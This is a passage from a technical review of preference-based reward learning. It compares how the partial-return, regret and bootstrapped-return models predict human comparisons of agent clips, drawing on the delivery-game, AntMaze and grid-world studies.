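This is potential shaping, which adds to each reward the value of some function at the next state (discounted if the task uses discounting) minus its value at the current state. Potential shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and here the function is V*. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh use the related identity that a reward equals the action value minus the expected value of the next state, whereas an advantage subtracts the value of the current state. Their method converts action values into rewards and fits these to people's choices by the summed-reward rule.

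The regret model is a restricted version of the free summed-reward model. Optimal advantages always have a maximum of 0 in each state, whereas free rewards can take any values. Knox and colleagues also prove that if the highest reward in every state is 0, the optimal advantages equal the rewards. The regret model can therefore produce every set of numbers whose maximum is 0 in every state, and no others. So whatever answers people give, the best free summed-reward fit has a training loss no higher than that of the best regret fit. Regret may still predict new answers better when data are scarce, because a more restricted model is less able to fit noise. With enough data, that lead should disappear.

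### Rewards fixed in advance

Experimenters can keep the reward from absorbing regret by choosing the reward themselves. Knox and colleagues did this in their 2022 paper, using a delivery game on a grid in which participants learned the rewards as amounts of money. A move cost 1 dollar on white road and 2 on brick, a roadblock cost 1, and hitting a sheep cost 50. A coin earned 1 dollar and the destination earned 50. To compare how well the preference models predicted participants' choices, the researchers put these amounts into each model and fitted only the overall scale.

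With the rewards fixed, the summed-reward model cannot replace −1 and −1 with 0 and −2, so at any scale it gives each of the two walks from distance 5 a 0.50 probability of being preferred. If most people prefer the walk towards the goal, summed reward fails to predict this, and regret can explain it using the same rewards that the participants learned. A history-dependent reward that nobody taught them could also explain it, since participants might dislike seeing a driver turn back regardless of how that affects the summed reward.

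Kim and colleagues' disagreements with their script are also misfits of a fixed reward, because the script summed the benchmark's task reward without adjusting it to human answers. If the robot flips during the clip, regret can explain the rejection of the flipped robot without adding anything to the task reward. A robot on its back may never reach the goal, so it loses most of its expected future reward when it flips.

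In simulations, researchers know the true reward and must decide how the simulated judge uses it. The judge in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) follows regret. It compares whole runs of a task instead of short clips, so that fitting summed reward to its answers does not introduce a mismatch. This suits the paper's purpose of testing whether a method can repair a faulty reward function. With short clips, an unconstrained reward could have fitted the answers perfectly and still been a table of advantages instead of the reward the researchers were trying to recover. The drawback of using whole runs is that each answer gives less information about which steps led to it.

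### Rewards of a restricted form

Researchers often restrict the form of the reward they fit. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards for the delivery game from people's answers, they used a weighted sum of six features, with the same weights everywhere on the map. This form can represent the reward, since brick carries the same penalty everywhere, but it cannot represent the advantage. Driving onto brick has an advantage of 0 where it is the only way to the destination, but −1 where a white road of the same length runs alongside, because choosing the brick then loses 1 unit of reward. A single weight for brick cannot match both values, however much data is used. The regret model can match both with the same six features because it calculates the advantages from the rewards and the map.

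In the road example, if every move must have the same reward, all two-move clips that stop short of the goal have the same summed reward, whichever way the agent walks.

Fitting one reward to clips from several maps can also produce a misfit. If the goal lies to the left on one road and to the right on another, a step to the left has an advantage of 0 on the first road and −2 on the second. A reward that does not depend on the goal's location cannot fit regret-based choices on both roads.

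Chance can also restrict a reward that seems unrestricted. Change in expected return, like regret, is a sum of one number per transition, but that number depends on where the agent ends up. For the lottery ticket, it is 998 after a win and −2 after a loss, although the state and action are the same. A reward that takes only the state and action as input, as in Kim and colleagues' Markov network, must give both transitions the same number. It can therefore match regret, which leaves out luck, but not judgements based on outcomes.

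Assmus and colleagues argue that a judge would prefer an agent moving closer to its goal over one moving away, even if the average distance to the goal is the same in both clips, and that summed reward may not capture this. On the road, 5→4→3 and 3→4→5 are such a pair. A reward that depends only on distance gives both clips the same total, but a reward that can differ between moves can separate them, for example by giving 0 for each move towards the goal and −2 for each move away.

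A history-dependent reward could also explain many of these misfits, since the earlier part of a clip shows which way the agent is heading. So a misfit under a restricted reward is weak evidence for either explanation until researchers relax the restriction and check whether the misfit remains.

### Rewards fitted freely

A reward is completely free if every transition has its own number. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Knox and colleagues describe doing this with one feature for each combination of state, action and next state. What the program learns about one transition then doesn't carry over to others, so fitting the reward takes a lot of data. A grid of 150 cells with four moves has up to 600 state-action combinations. In one simulation on grids of up to this size, Knox and colleagues used 100,000 noiseless comparisons.

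If such a model has seen every transition in many different clips and still mispredicts new choices, the judge's scores are not additive. This rules out both summed Markov reward and regret with a Markov reward. One remaining possibility is that the judge gives more weight to where a clip ends than to where it began.

The clips 5→6→5 and 6→5→6 contain the same two moves in opposite orders. An additive score gives a move the same number wherever it comes, so every additive score ties the clips. Regret, for instance, is 2 for both. A judge who adds the end value to the partial return and ignores the start scores the first clip −2 − 5 = −7 and the second −2 − 6 = −8, and so prefers the first with a probability of 0.73. The same is true of d→d+1→d and d+1→d→d+1 at any distance d from the goal. Every additive score ties them, but this judge prefers the first because it ends nearer the goal.

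The judge in this example has an ordinary Markov reward and does not care about the order of the moves. Yet the choices look like an order effect, and a researcher could easily mistake them for history dependence. A history-dependent reward would also fit them.

More generally, suppose a judge adds b times the end value to the partial return and subtracts a times the start value. Knox and colleagues fitted a model that includes this one. Some rearrangement gives

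score = sum of [reward + a × (V*(next) − V*(current))] + (b − a) × V*(end)

The sum in front is additive, so a freely chosen reward can absorb it for any a. If a and b are equal, the last term vanishes. Both are 0 for partial return and 1 for change in expected return. If a and b differ, the last term remains, and 5→6→5 scores exactly b − a higher than 6→5→6. The weights that Knox and colleagues estimated from people's answers do differ. The model of Assmus and colleagues has a similar leftover term because it scores the last step by the judge's estimate of its action value and has no start value to offset it.

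Other kinds of judge can break the tie as well. The table gives an example of each, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

| How the judge scores a clip | 5→6→5 | 6→5→6 | Probability of preferring 5→6→5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated regret (any additive score gives a tie) | −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Partial return plus end value | −7 | −8 | 0.73 |
| Negated regret with a discount factor of 0.9 | −1.12 | −1.01 | 0.47 |
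| Negated regret, with the last move counted twice | −2 | −4 | 0.88 |
| Partial return, with an unrecorded coin at 6 | −1 | −2 | 0.73 |
| Partial return, with 1 off for retreating straight after an advance | −2 | −3 | 0.73 |

The judge who discounts gives less weight to later mistakes, and so slightly prefers the clip that ends farther from the goal. This causes a misfit only if the preference model uses a different discount factor. If the factors match, the model can fit discounted regret just as it fits undiscounted regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that matching the judge's discounting is best, but point out that nobody can observe it and that people typically don't discount at the constant rate the standard formula assumes.

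Counting the last move twice is a simple case of unequal weighting. It gives the retreat more weight when it comes last, so the resulting preference resembles that of a judge who looks at end values.

The coin is worth 1, and an agent that starts at 6 has already taken it. If the state recorded whether the coin was still there, the two clips would contain different transitions, and a free Markov reward could give them different totals. Often the learner can only estimate what the state leaves out. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that uses an imperfect model of the environment to form beliefs about the hidden part of the state. Errors in those beliefs distort the fitted reward, in addition to the usual error from limited data.

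Only the last judge in the table objects to the order itself. So a preference for 5→6→5 would show that people's scores are not additive, but not that their reward depends on history.

Disagreement between people, by contrast, cannot break this tie. If each person has their own additive score, each is indifferent between the two clips, so their pooled answers split evenly, even if people occasionally answer at random.

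### The AntMaze labels

The strongest evidence offered for history dependence in ordinary tasks is the gap on AntMaze between agents trained with a Markov network and agents trained with Preference Transformer. The Markov network has two layers of 256 units and takes the whole recorded state and the action as input, so its reward is far less restricted than a weighted sum of six features. The gap would reflect human judgement only if the judges relied on information that such a network cannot use.

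Kim and colleagues told judges of AntMaze to give first priority to reaching the goal as soon as possible without wandering or falling. Judges were to mark down a robot that had fallen, was hovering or was moving away from the goal, even if it was the closer of the two. If the two were almost tied, judges were to decide by the distance each had moved.

Single transitions contain nearly all of this information. The simulated ant's state includes its position, body orientation and velocity, so a Markov reward can be low whenever the ant is on its back or heading the wrong way. Summing such rewards also penalises wandering, because each stretch in the wrong direction lowers the total. The ant's direction is a property of a single step, although Kim and colleagues give it as an example of long-term context.

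This reading requires the reward to reflect the layout of the walls, because the right direction in a maze follows the corridors. It also requires that the goal stay in one place or that the state include its location.

If both conditions hold, expressing these judgements requires neither regret nor history. The judges may well have judged by regret, but the network could have fitted those judgements anyway, so regret would not explain why it did badly. Closeness to the goal may be an exception. The instructions imply that the closer robot is better, other things being equal, and judges who looked at where each robot stood when the clip stopped would have added a value for that final position. A reward at every step for being near the goal should approximate that value, since a robot does not get far in three seconds.

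A network trained on few labels may not learn a function that it is able to express. Kim and colleagues collected 100 comparisons for each medium-maze dataset and 1,000 for each large-maze dataset. Each comparison involves two clips of 100 steps, so one label has to inform the rewards of 200 transitions. From 100 labels, the network must learn which transitions mattered and which way the corridors lead. A transformer may make better use of so few labels for reasons unrelated to how people judge.

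The Markov network's large deficit on the scripted labels supports this interpretation, because human judgement cannot have caused it. On one medium-maze dataset, the agent trained with the Markov network scored 19 with human labels but only 4 with scripted labels, which match the network's assumptions exactly.

Limited data and network design could thus explain the gap, although the scores do not prove this. To establish a misfit that requires a different explanation of human judgement, researchers would need to fit a well-trained Markov network to many more AntMaze comparisons and find that it still mispredicts new ones. Regret with a Markov reward could not explain that result, and a history-dependent reward would be only one of several possible explanations.

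## What people did when asked to compare clips

We can't tell from the AntMaze labels how the judges turned their reward into choices, because nobody knows exactly what that reward was. Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching people the rewards before asking them to compare clips. Their study was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, two years after the preprint.

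### A delivery game with known rewards

The participants learned the delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, where a van moves one cell at a time until it reaches the destination or hits a sheep. Coins stay in place after the van drives over them, so repeating a move from the same cell earns the same amount each time. The reward depends only on the van's position and its next move, so it is Markov by construction.

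The researchers designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. This makes the game a harder test of the regret explanation, which assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour.

Each session began with instructions and practice drives on small maps that each taught one or two rules. After two drives on the real map, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. They could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers and counted "same" as half a vote for each clip.

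The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They removed 58 for low scores on a survey about the rules and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 usable answers about 1,245 different pairs of clips, or roughly 36 per person.

Removing almost two thirds of the participants could have influenced the result. Two of the seven survey questions asked whether hitting a roadblock or driving on brick is ever a good choice. The right answer to both is yes, because a small loss now can prevent a larger one later. The survey therefore favoured people who look beyond the immediate reward, as the regret model assumes people do. A person could miss both questions and still pass, so this probably explains little of the result. But the comparisons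 came from people who understood the game well, a standard most recruits did not meet.

### Choosing pairs on which the models disagree

The researchers listed every possible three-move clip on the map and paired the clips with one another, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They described each pair by how much its two clips differed in partial return and in change in state value. The change in state value is the end value minus the start value, and it measures how far a clip improved the van's prospects.

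The partial-return model uses only the first difference, in reward earned. The regret model adds the difference in the change in state value, because moves in this game are deterministic. Suppose the first clip earned 1 dollar less than the second, but its change in state value was 3 dollars higher. Partial return favours the second clip by 1 dollar, and regret favours the first by 2. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the comparison more informative, but the study can't be used to estimate how often the models would disagree about ordinary clips.

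They later added a second batch of pairs. In some pairs only one clip ended the game, and in others both did, but after different numbers of moves. They added these pairs only to help the partial-return model, which had learned very poor rewards from the first batch.

The paper gives 1,437 answers for the first batch and 311 for the second, which is 64 short of the total of 1,812. It also describes the first batch as 79 per cent of the total, which is correct if the total is 1,812 but not if it is 1,748, the sum of the two figures. The figure of 311 is therefore probably a mistake for 375.

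### The clips' start and end states affected the answers

One of the tests uses only pairs in which the first clip earned exactly 1 dollar less than the second. The partial-return model gives all these pairs the same probability that people choose the first clip, so the answers should differ only by chance. Under the regret model, people should choose the first clip more often the more its change in state value exceeds the second clip's. The test does not depend on the logistic rule or on the scale of the rewards.

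People's answers followed the regret model's prediction. Among pairs with a gap of 1 dollar, and again among pairs with a gap of 2 dollars, Knox and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.3 between people's choices and the difference between the two clips' changes in state value (p < 0.0001). A rank correlation is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they always rise together. The other gaps had too few answers, or had pairs on only one side of the point where the regret model predicts indifference.

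A correlation of 0.3 is moderate, but the partial-return model predicts none. However, the test does not establish regret as the explanation, because people who looked at where each van ended up and ignored where it started could produce a similar correlation.

The researchers then measured how well each model predicted answers that they had not used to fit it. They put the true dollar amounts into the models, fitted the scale of the rewards on nine tenths of the answers, and computed the loss on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had served as the test. They also fitted a more flexible model with three free weights:

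score = w1 × V*(start) + w2 × partial return + w3 × V*(end)

| Model | Mean loss on held-out answers | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing (0.50 for every pair) | 0.693 | – |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.073 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.120 |
| Free weights | 0.548 | 0.145 |

Partial return achieves about half of the improvement that the free weights achieve, and regret achieves about five sixths. The differences are small for a single answer. The regret model's mean loss of 0.573 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.56 for the answer a person gave, compared with 0.54 for partial return and 0.50 for guessing. Over 1,812 answers, the regret model's advantage adds up to about 85 units of log-probability. If the answers were independent, they would be about 10^37 times as probable under regret as under partial return. Each person gave dozens of answers, so they are not independent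 and this ratio overstates the evidence, but it would have to do so enormously for the ranking of the two models to be in doubt.

All the losses are high, partly because every "same" answer adds at least 0.693 whatever the model predicts, and partly because people's answers are noisy. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for noise by assuming a 10 per cent chance of a random answer. Knox and colleagues added a chance of a random answer to their models and fitted its size, but this improved none of the losses.

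### People counted the start about half as much as regret requires

The fitted weights show how people's choices departed from the regret model. The table lists them, scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, beside the weights each simpler model would require.

| | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected-return model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
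| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's answers | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

People gave almost the same weight to a dollar the van could still earn after the clip as to a dollar it earned during the clip. They allowed for how good the van's position was at the start, but only about half as much as regret requires.

In the two walks on the road, one agent goes from 9 to 7 steps from the goal, and the other goes the wrong way, from 3 to 5. Before scaling, the fitted weights were −0.18 on the value of the start state, 0.34 on partial return and 0.32 on the value of the end state. They give the good walk a score of −1.30 and the bad walk −1.74, so the predicted probability that people prefer the good walk is 0.61. With the same weight on partial return, the regret model predicts 0.80. The expected-return model ignores the start, so it favours the agent that finishes closer and predicts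 0.34.

Knox and colleagues point out that the fitted weights are closer to those of regret than to those of partial return. But −0.53 is about halfway between −1 and 0, so the weights are almost as close to those of the expected-return model, which ignores the start. The published losses do not include that model, so they do not show whether regret predicts people's answers better than it does.

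The weight of −0.53 is also an average over 50 people. Each of them may have counted the start at half its value, or about half of them may have counted it in full, as regret requires, while the others ignored it. Pooling answers from two such groups would give a weight somewhere in the middle. Individual weights would be hard to estimate from about 36 answers per person, and the researchers did not report any.

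Because the start and end weights differ in size, people's scores are not quite additive. On the road, the gap of 0.14 between the unscaled weights implies that people will prefer 5→6→5 to 6→5→6 with a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.50. Reliably detecting a preference this weak would take around 1,600 answers. The weights also have no reported margin of error. Still, the free-weights model has a clearly lower loss than regret on held-out answers, so people's departure from regret is probably real.

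### Rewards learned from the answers

Knox and colleagues also tested the models on their intended use, learning a reward that nobody has written down. They hid the dollar amounts from the program, fitted a six-feature reward to the answers, and worked out the best behaviour under that reward. They scored this behaviour in true dollars, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

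With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, and the regret model usually scored slightly higher. When the researchers split the answers into smaller sets of 18 to 91, the regret model reached the near-optimal level more often. The difference was statistically significant at every set size except the smallest, where p was 0.076.

The gap between partial return and regret was largest when the researchers used only the first batch of answers. The reward learned with partial return led to a score of −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the one learned with regret led to 0.999. This gap is weak evidence about how people judge. The researchers got the same two scores when they used all the answers except those involving a clip that ended early. Comparisons between equally long clips can't be used to determine a constant added to every reward, and with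 the wrong constant the van does best by never arriving.

Regret lost its advantage when the researchers tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same dollar amounts, where they found no significant difference between the models at any amount of data. Regret was also slower to fit, because the program has to estimate the best future reward under every reward function it tries. The researchers approximated this using 70 precomputed policies, leaving out any that were optimal for the true reward so that the policies wouldn't reveal it.

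The free-weights model predicted people's answers best, but the regret model produced driving that was as good or better, regardless of the amount of data. As in the robotics experiments, how well the trained agent performs is a poor guide to which model describes people.

### Changing how people judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the first study, tested whether they could get people to follow a chosen rule when comparing clips. They taught participants the same rewards as before, then displayed the relevant numbers beside each clip, trained participants to calculate them, or changed only the wording of the question.

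The table gives the percentage of answers that agree with each target rule when the rule always picks the higher-scoring clip. People in each control group made the same kind of comparison, but nobody tried to influence them.

| Change | Target rule | People (changed / control) | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
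| Numbers displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Question, in a game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
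| Question, in a game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing people the numbers for either rule made them follow that rule more closely. One group saw each clip's partial return. Another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and the two values used to calculate it. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use these numbers and asked every group which clip showed better behaviour. This method requires knowing the true reward, so it can't be used to learn an unknown one, but it shows that people's judgements can change considerably.

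The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups judged different pairs. In 21 per cent of the control group's comparisons, one clip ended the game early. The share was 46 per cent for people who saw partial returns and 41 per cent for those who saw regret. If the models predict answers to such pairs unusually well or badly, some of the difference between the groups comes from the different mix of pairs.

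The training experiment fixed this by giving every group the same 500 pairs. One group learned to calculate the "score so far", which is the partial return. The other learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the end value. The two clips in a pair always began in the same cell, so the start value cancelled and this sum ranked them exactly as regret does. The researchers gave both groups practice with feedback and told them how not to choose. Agreement with the target rule rose by 22 percentage points for partial return and by 7 for regret.

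Part of this rise must come from how the question was worded. The researchers asked the control group which path it preferred, but they asked each trained group which path had the highest score of the kind it had just learned to calculate. The trained groups' answers therefore show that people can apply either rule when asked, but not that training changed anyone's preferences.

Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 in the group trained on partial return and 6.3 in the group trained on regret. The regret group had learned to add the end value to the summed reward and had never needed the start value, so their higher rating supports counting what comes after the clip but is not evidence for or against regret's allowance for the start.

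### Training that did not carry over

People can't be trained on a task whose reward is unknown, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new groups on the delivery game and tested them on a different one, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. Reaching the destination still gave a reward of 50, but each move gave −5, or −15 in an asteroid field, and the worst outcome gave −100.

Training on partial return carried over to the second game, where agreement with that rule was 26 points higher than in the control group. Training on regret made no difference. The researchers think that learning a demanding calculation and then a second game tired people out. In support of this, the group trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than the group trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point difficulty scale) and rated its ability to calculate the score lower (4.6 against 6.0).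 Yet it agreed with the rule it had been taught more often than the other group did with its own (6.6 against 4.8).

Another explanation is that there was little room for improvement. The control group's choices already agreed with regret 73 per cent of the time, and even people who were shown each clip's regret reached only 76 per cent. With ten people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a gain of a few points. The researchers also mention this possibility, and suggest that training people's intuition for regret might work better than making them calculate it.

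### The wording of the question

Changing the question is the easiest method in practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" For partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and agreement with partial return rose from 55 to 65 per cent. For regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. Agreement with regret fell by about a percentage point, which was not a significant change, although the paper's summary table lists a small rise.

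People still considered the future when asked about immediate outcomes. A plot of the answers shows that they favoured clips that left the van in a better position, whichever question they had answered.

They repeated the experiment on the map with tunnels, where a good decision can have a bad outcome through luck. They again asked about decision-making to encourage regret, and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage change in expected return. Neither question significantly increased agreement with its intended rule, though the second increased agreement with regret. Without any influence, people agreed with change in expected return 68 per cent of the time and with regret 66 per cent. This two-point difference among ten people is too small to show whether they judge decisions or outcomes.

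The significance tests in all these small experiments treat each answer as a separate observation, but each group's answers came from only nine or ten people, so one or two unusual participants could produce much of a difference between groups. The researchers also weakened the evidence by filtering out participants. They removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment, including nine of the 19 assigned to partial return but only one of the 11 assigned to regret, and 33 of 60 from the experiment on wording. They lost the record of how many they removed from the experiment with displayed numbers.

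When the fitting assumed the rule that people had been encouraged to follow, the rewards learned from their answers were mostly better than those learned from the control groups' answers. The main exception was training people to use partial return, which made them follow the rule more closely but produced rewards that led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the same undetermined constant that ruined partial-return learning in the first study.

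### What the control groups add

Nobody tried to influence the control groups, so they also serve as small replications of the first study. The table shows their agreement with each rule in the games without chance.

| Control group | People | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed to the others | 42 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
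| Question | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| New game | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Regret is ahead in all four, but the first group, the control group, may be the first study's own data rather than a repetition, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not say so. The control group supplied two batches of answers, from 42 and 8 people, and the second batch contained 375 pairs. The first study also had 50 people, and its second batch would have to contain 375 pairs to match the study's total. The first batches are also close in size, at 1,418 and 1,437 pairs.

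The control group's practice drives displayed the best possible score from the start and the opportunity cost of the route, so participants had met the idea of regret before they judged any clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they taught the game the same way in this experiment as in the first study. If that includes the displays, the first study may have encouraged people to judge by regret.

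The practice drives showed the other three groups only the score so far, which, if anything, should have encouraged them to judge by partial return. Their choices still agreed with regret more often than with partial return, by 13 to 15 percentage points. So the first study's main finding, that people look beyond the reward earned during the clip, doesn't seem to depend on the practice screens.

But these groups' results cannot confirm the finding about the start value. Both clips in each pair began in the same place, so regret and expected return predict the same choices. Only the first study's pairs, and perhaps the first control group's, show how much people allow for a good or bad start.

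The new game extends the result to a second set of rewards. But it is another small grid with three-move clips and no randomness, and the same research group tested it on only ten people. Judging a few seconds of a walking robot is a different task because people can't count the moves left to the goal.

### Consequences for the two explanations

In the first study, summed reward failed to predict people's choices even though the reward they had learned was Markov. Counting what comes after the clip removed much of the misfit without any change to the reward. A misfit can therefore come from the rule people use to judge clips, and is not by itself evidence of history dependence.

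This does not show that people's own rewards are Markov. Participants received a flat $5, so the van's earnings were not theirs, and they may have cared about things the game did not reward or penalize, such as the van doubling back. The coin rule is another possible source of history dependence. In most games a coin disappears once collected, and a participant who assumed this would value a second visit to a coin less than the first. The survey of the rules did not ask about coins.

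Knox and colleagues did not fit any history-dependent model, so their losses do not show whether one would have predicted the answers better than regret. Their clips were also at most three moves long, which left little history to affect the answers, whereas Kim and colleagues' clips were 100 steps long.

The second study suggests that the way researchers ask for comparisons may also contribute to the misfit. Every group learned the same rewards, yet asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by ten points. Datasets could differ in the same way. Christiano and colleagues' instructions resemble the question about immediate outcomes, whereas Kim and colleagues' instructions drew attention to where the robot was heading. Summed reward may well fit the first dataset better than the second, even if both groups of judges wanted the same things from the robot.

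A researcher who finds that people's choices depart from summed reward should therefore look at the instructions before changing the reward. The delivery game is also a good place to test history dependence, because its rewards are known and Knox and colleagues have released people's answers. One could add a single bit of memory to the regret model, such as whether the van has just turned back, and see whether the loss on held-out answers falls below 0.573.

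## Judgements that rest on beliefs about what happens next

People in the delivery game took account of what the van could still earn after the clip, which Knox and colleagues calculated by assuming the best possible driving. The people watching had to imagine what would happen next, and may have imagined something different. Some may have misremembered the map, or expected a van that had just driven badly to keep driving badly. Several preference models include the reward expected after a clip ends, and they differ mainly in whose behaviour that expectation is based on.

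### The judge's own forecast

Marklund and Van Roy use the judge's own forecast:

bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

Here V(end) is the reward the judge expects after the clip, and this expectation can be wrong. If it equals V*, the score is the same as in Knox and colleagues' expected-return model.

Their example is a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. In one clip the robot takes one step to the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, the robot starts in cell 2, the treasure is in cell 7 and each move has a reward of −1. Anna knows that the row ends at cell 1. Ben believes that it wraps around, so that a robot leaving cell 1 on the left reappears in cell 7.

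| Clip | Partial return | Anna's forecast | Anna's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2→1 | −1 | −6 | −7 | −1 | −2 |
| 2→3→4 | −2 | −3 | −5 | −3 | −5 |

Anna prefers the two steps to the right with probability 0.88, and Ben prefers the step to the left with probability 0.95. They want the same thing and disagree only about the grid. Partial return can't represent this disagreement, because it gives both of them the same 0.73 probability of preferring the step to the left.

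Suppose a learning agent knows that the row doesn't wrap and assumes that Ben judges by regret. Ben's choices then imply that moving left from cell 2 is a best action. On the real row that move leads away from the treasure, so the agent can explain Ben's choices only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy point out that an agent trained on such a reward would keep trying to move left from the leftmost cell, where it can only bump into the wall.

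An agent that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute Ben's mistake to his forecast, V, rather than to his reward. It can distinguish them because a reward counts whenever a clip includes the rewarded move, whereas a forecast counts only for the state where the clip stops. Ben is indifferent between 2→1→2 and 2→3→2, since both clips take two moves and end in cell 2. If the left edge were truly rewarding, he would prefer the first. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, unlimited comparisons of this kind reveal the judge's goal even if the judge's beliefs are false.

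Marklund and Van Roy cite a related approach from 2020, in which Ze Gong and Yu Zhang modelled people as rating behaviour by how far it departs from what they believe, perhaps wrongly, to be optimal. In the example above, this judge would make the same choice as Ben, because both clips start in the same cell and so the start value cancels.

### Recovering one goal from two judges

Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on a 5 by 5 grid with two simulated judges. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, so their reward was 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. Both expected the robot to make progress on 90 per cent of its moves and otherwise stay put. But one judge believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and therefore placed a high value on all the corners.

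Each clip showed three cells of a random walk. The judges chose between clips by the logistic rule, using bootstrapped return as the score. A program then fitted a reward and a forecast to each judge's choices. To make the problem harder, the researchers removed pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. With about 15,000 comparisons, the typical error in the fitted reward fell to 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. The program recovered the same goal from both judges.

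That is a lot of data for 25 cells. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 usable answers in their whole study, and real people would follow the assumed rule less exactly than the simulated judges did. The forecasts slowed learning. When the researchers multiplied one judge's forecasts by 2, 4 or 8, the program needed many more comparisons, because differences in forecast increasingly masked differences in reward. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same cell, because the forecasts then cancelled out. This helped most when the forecasts were large.

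### Credit for starting near the goal

Bootstrapped return leaves out the value of the start state, so an agent scores higher for having started in a good place. Consider the walks 2→1→0 and 9→8→7 on the road. Both agents walk perfectly, so both walks have a regret of 0. Both also have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return and regret models both predict indifference. A judge with accurate forecasts gives the first walk, which reaches the goal, a bootstrapped return of −2 and gives the second −2 − 7 = −9. The probability that this judge prefers the first walk is 0.999.

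The weights that Knox and colleagues fitted to people's answers give a prediction in between. They score these two walks at −0.32 and −1.30, which gives a probability of 0.73. Bootstrapped return with the same weight on partial return would give 0.92. Marklund and Van Roy note that adding a number for the starting state would be easy and would make the deterministic form of regret a special case of their model.

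### The future of the agent in the clip

A judge might instead ask how this particular agent will do if it carries on as before. Write Qπ(s, a) for the reward to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy π, good or bad. Assmus and colleagues use this quantity for the last step of a clip with L steps. Without discounting, their score is

score = r1 + r2 + … + r(L−1) + Qπ(last state, last action) + error

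The error allows for a judge who misjudges the agent's future, as long as the mistake stays within a fixed bound. (Readers who look up the paper should know that it prints the regret model with the sign reversed, so that the clip with more regret would be the likelier choice.)

Two related papers compare the agent's own future with the best possible one. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, score a clip by the sum, over its steps, of

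Qπ(s, a) − V*(s)

They call the negative of this "regret", and argue that the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), should not be called regret because it assumes that the agent behaves perfectly after each step. Their quantity also counts the mistakes the agent is likely to make later. It is called policy regret below to distinguish it from the regret of Knox and colleagues.

The difference matters even when two agents do the same thing in a clip. Suppose both walk from 5 to 4 to 3. After the clip, one walks straight to the goal, while the other wastes four moves on average before reaching it. The table gives each model's score for the two clips, without discounting or errors in the judge's estimates. The bootstrapped return scores are for a judge who expects the best behaviour after the clip.

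| Score | What the judge must know | Straight walker | Dawdler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated regret | The rewards, the environment and the best behaviour | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | The rewards; the forecast may be wrong | −5 | −5 |
| Assmus and colleagues | The rewards and roughly how the agent will continue | −5 | −9 |
| Negated policy regret | Everything regret requires, and how the agent will continue | 0 | −8 |

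Policy regret gives the dawdler a score of 8 for wasting four moves because it counts the same future waste at each of the two steps. In a 64-step clip, it would count that waste 64 times, ignoring discounting. It is hard to believe that people judge this way, and Cho and colleagues say it is unclear how people evaluate their preferences. Their main argument is that a learning program that assumes every clip came from an optimal agent may attribute a poor outcome to chance when the real cause was a poor policy. They therefore label each clip with the policy that produced it.

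The label enters the calculation through a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for varied behaviour. In this version, the optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy takes the action. A program can therefore fit a policy directly to the comparisons, as Contrastive Preference Learning does. Cho and colleagues subtract a second term, which measures how far the policy that made the clip is likely to depart from the best policy on later steps. In practice, they estimate this term from the next few steps of the clip.

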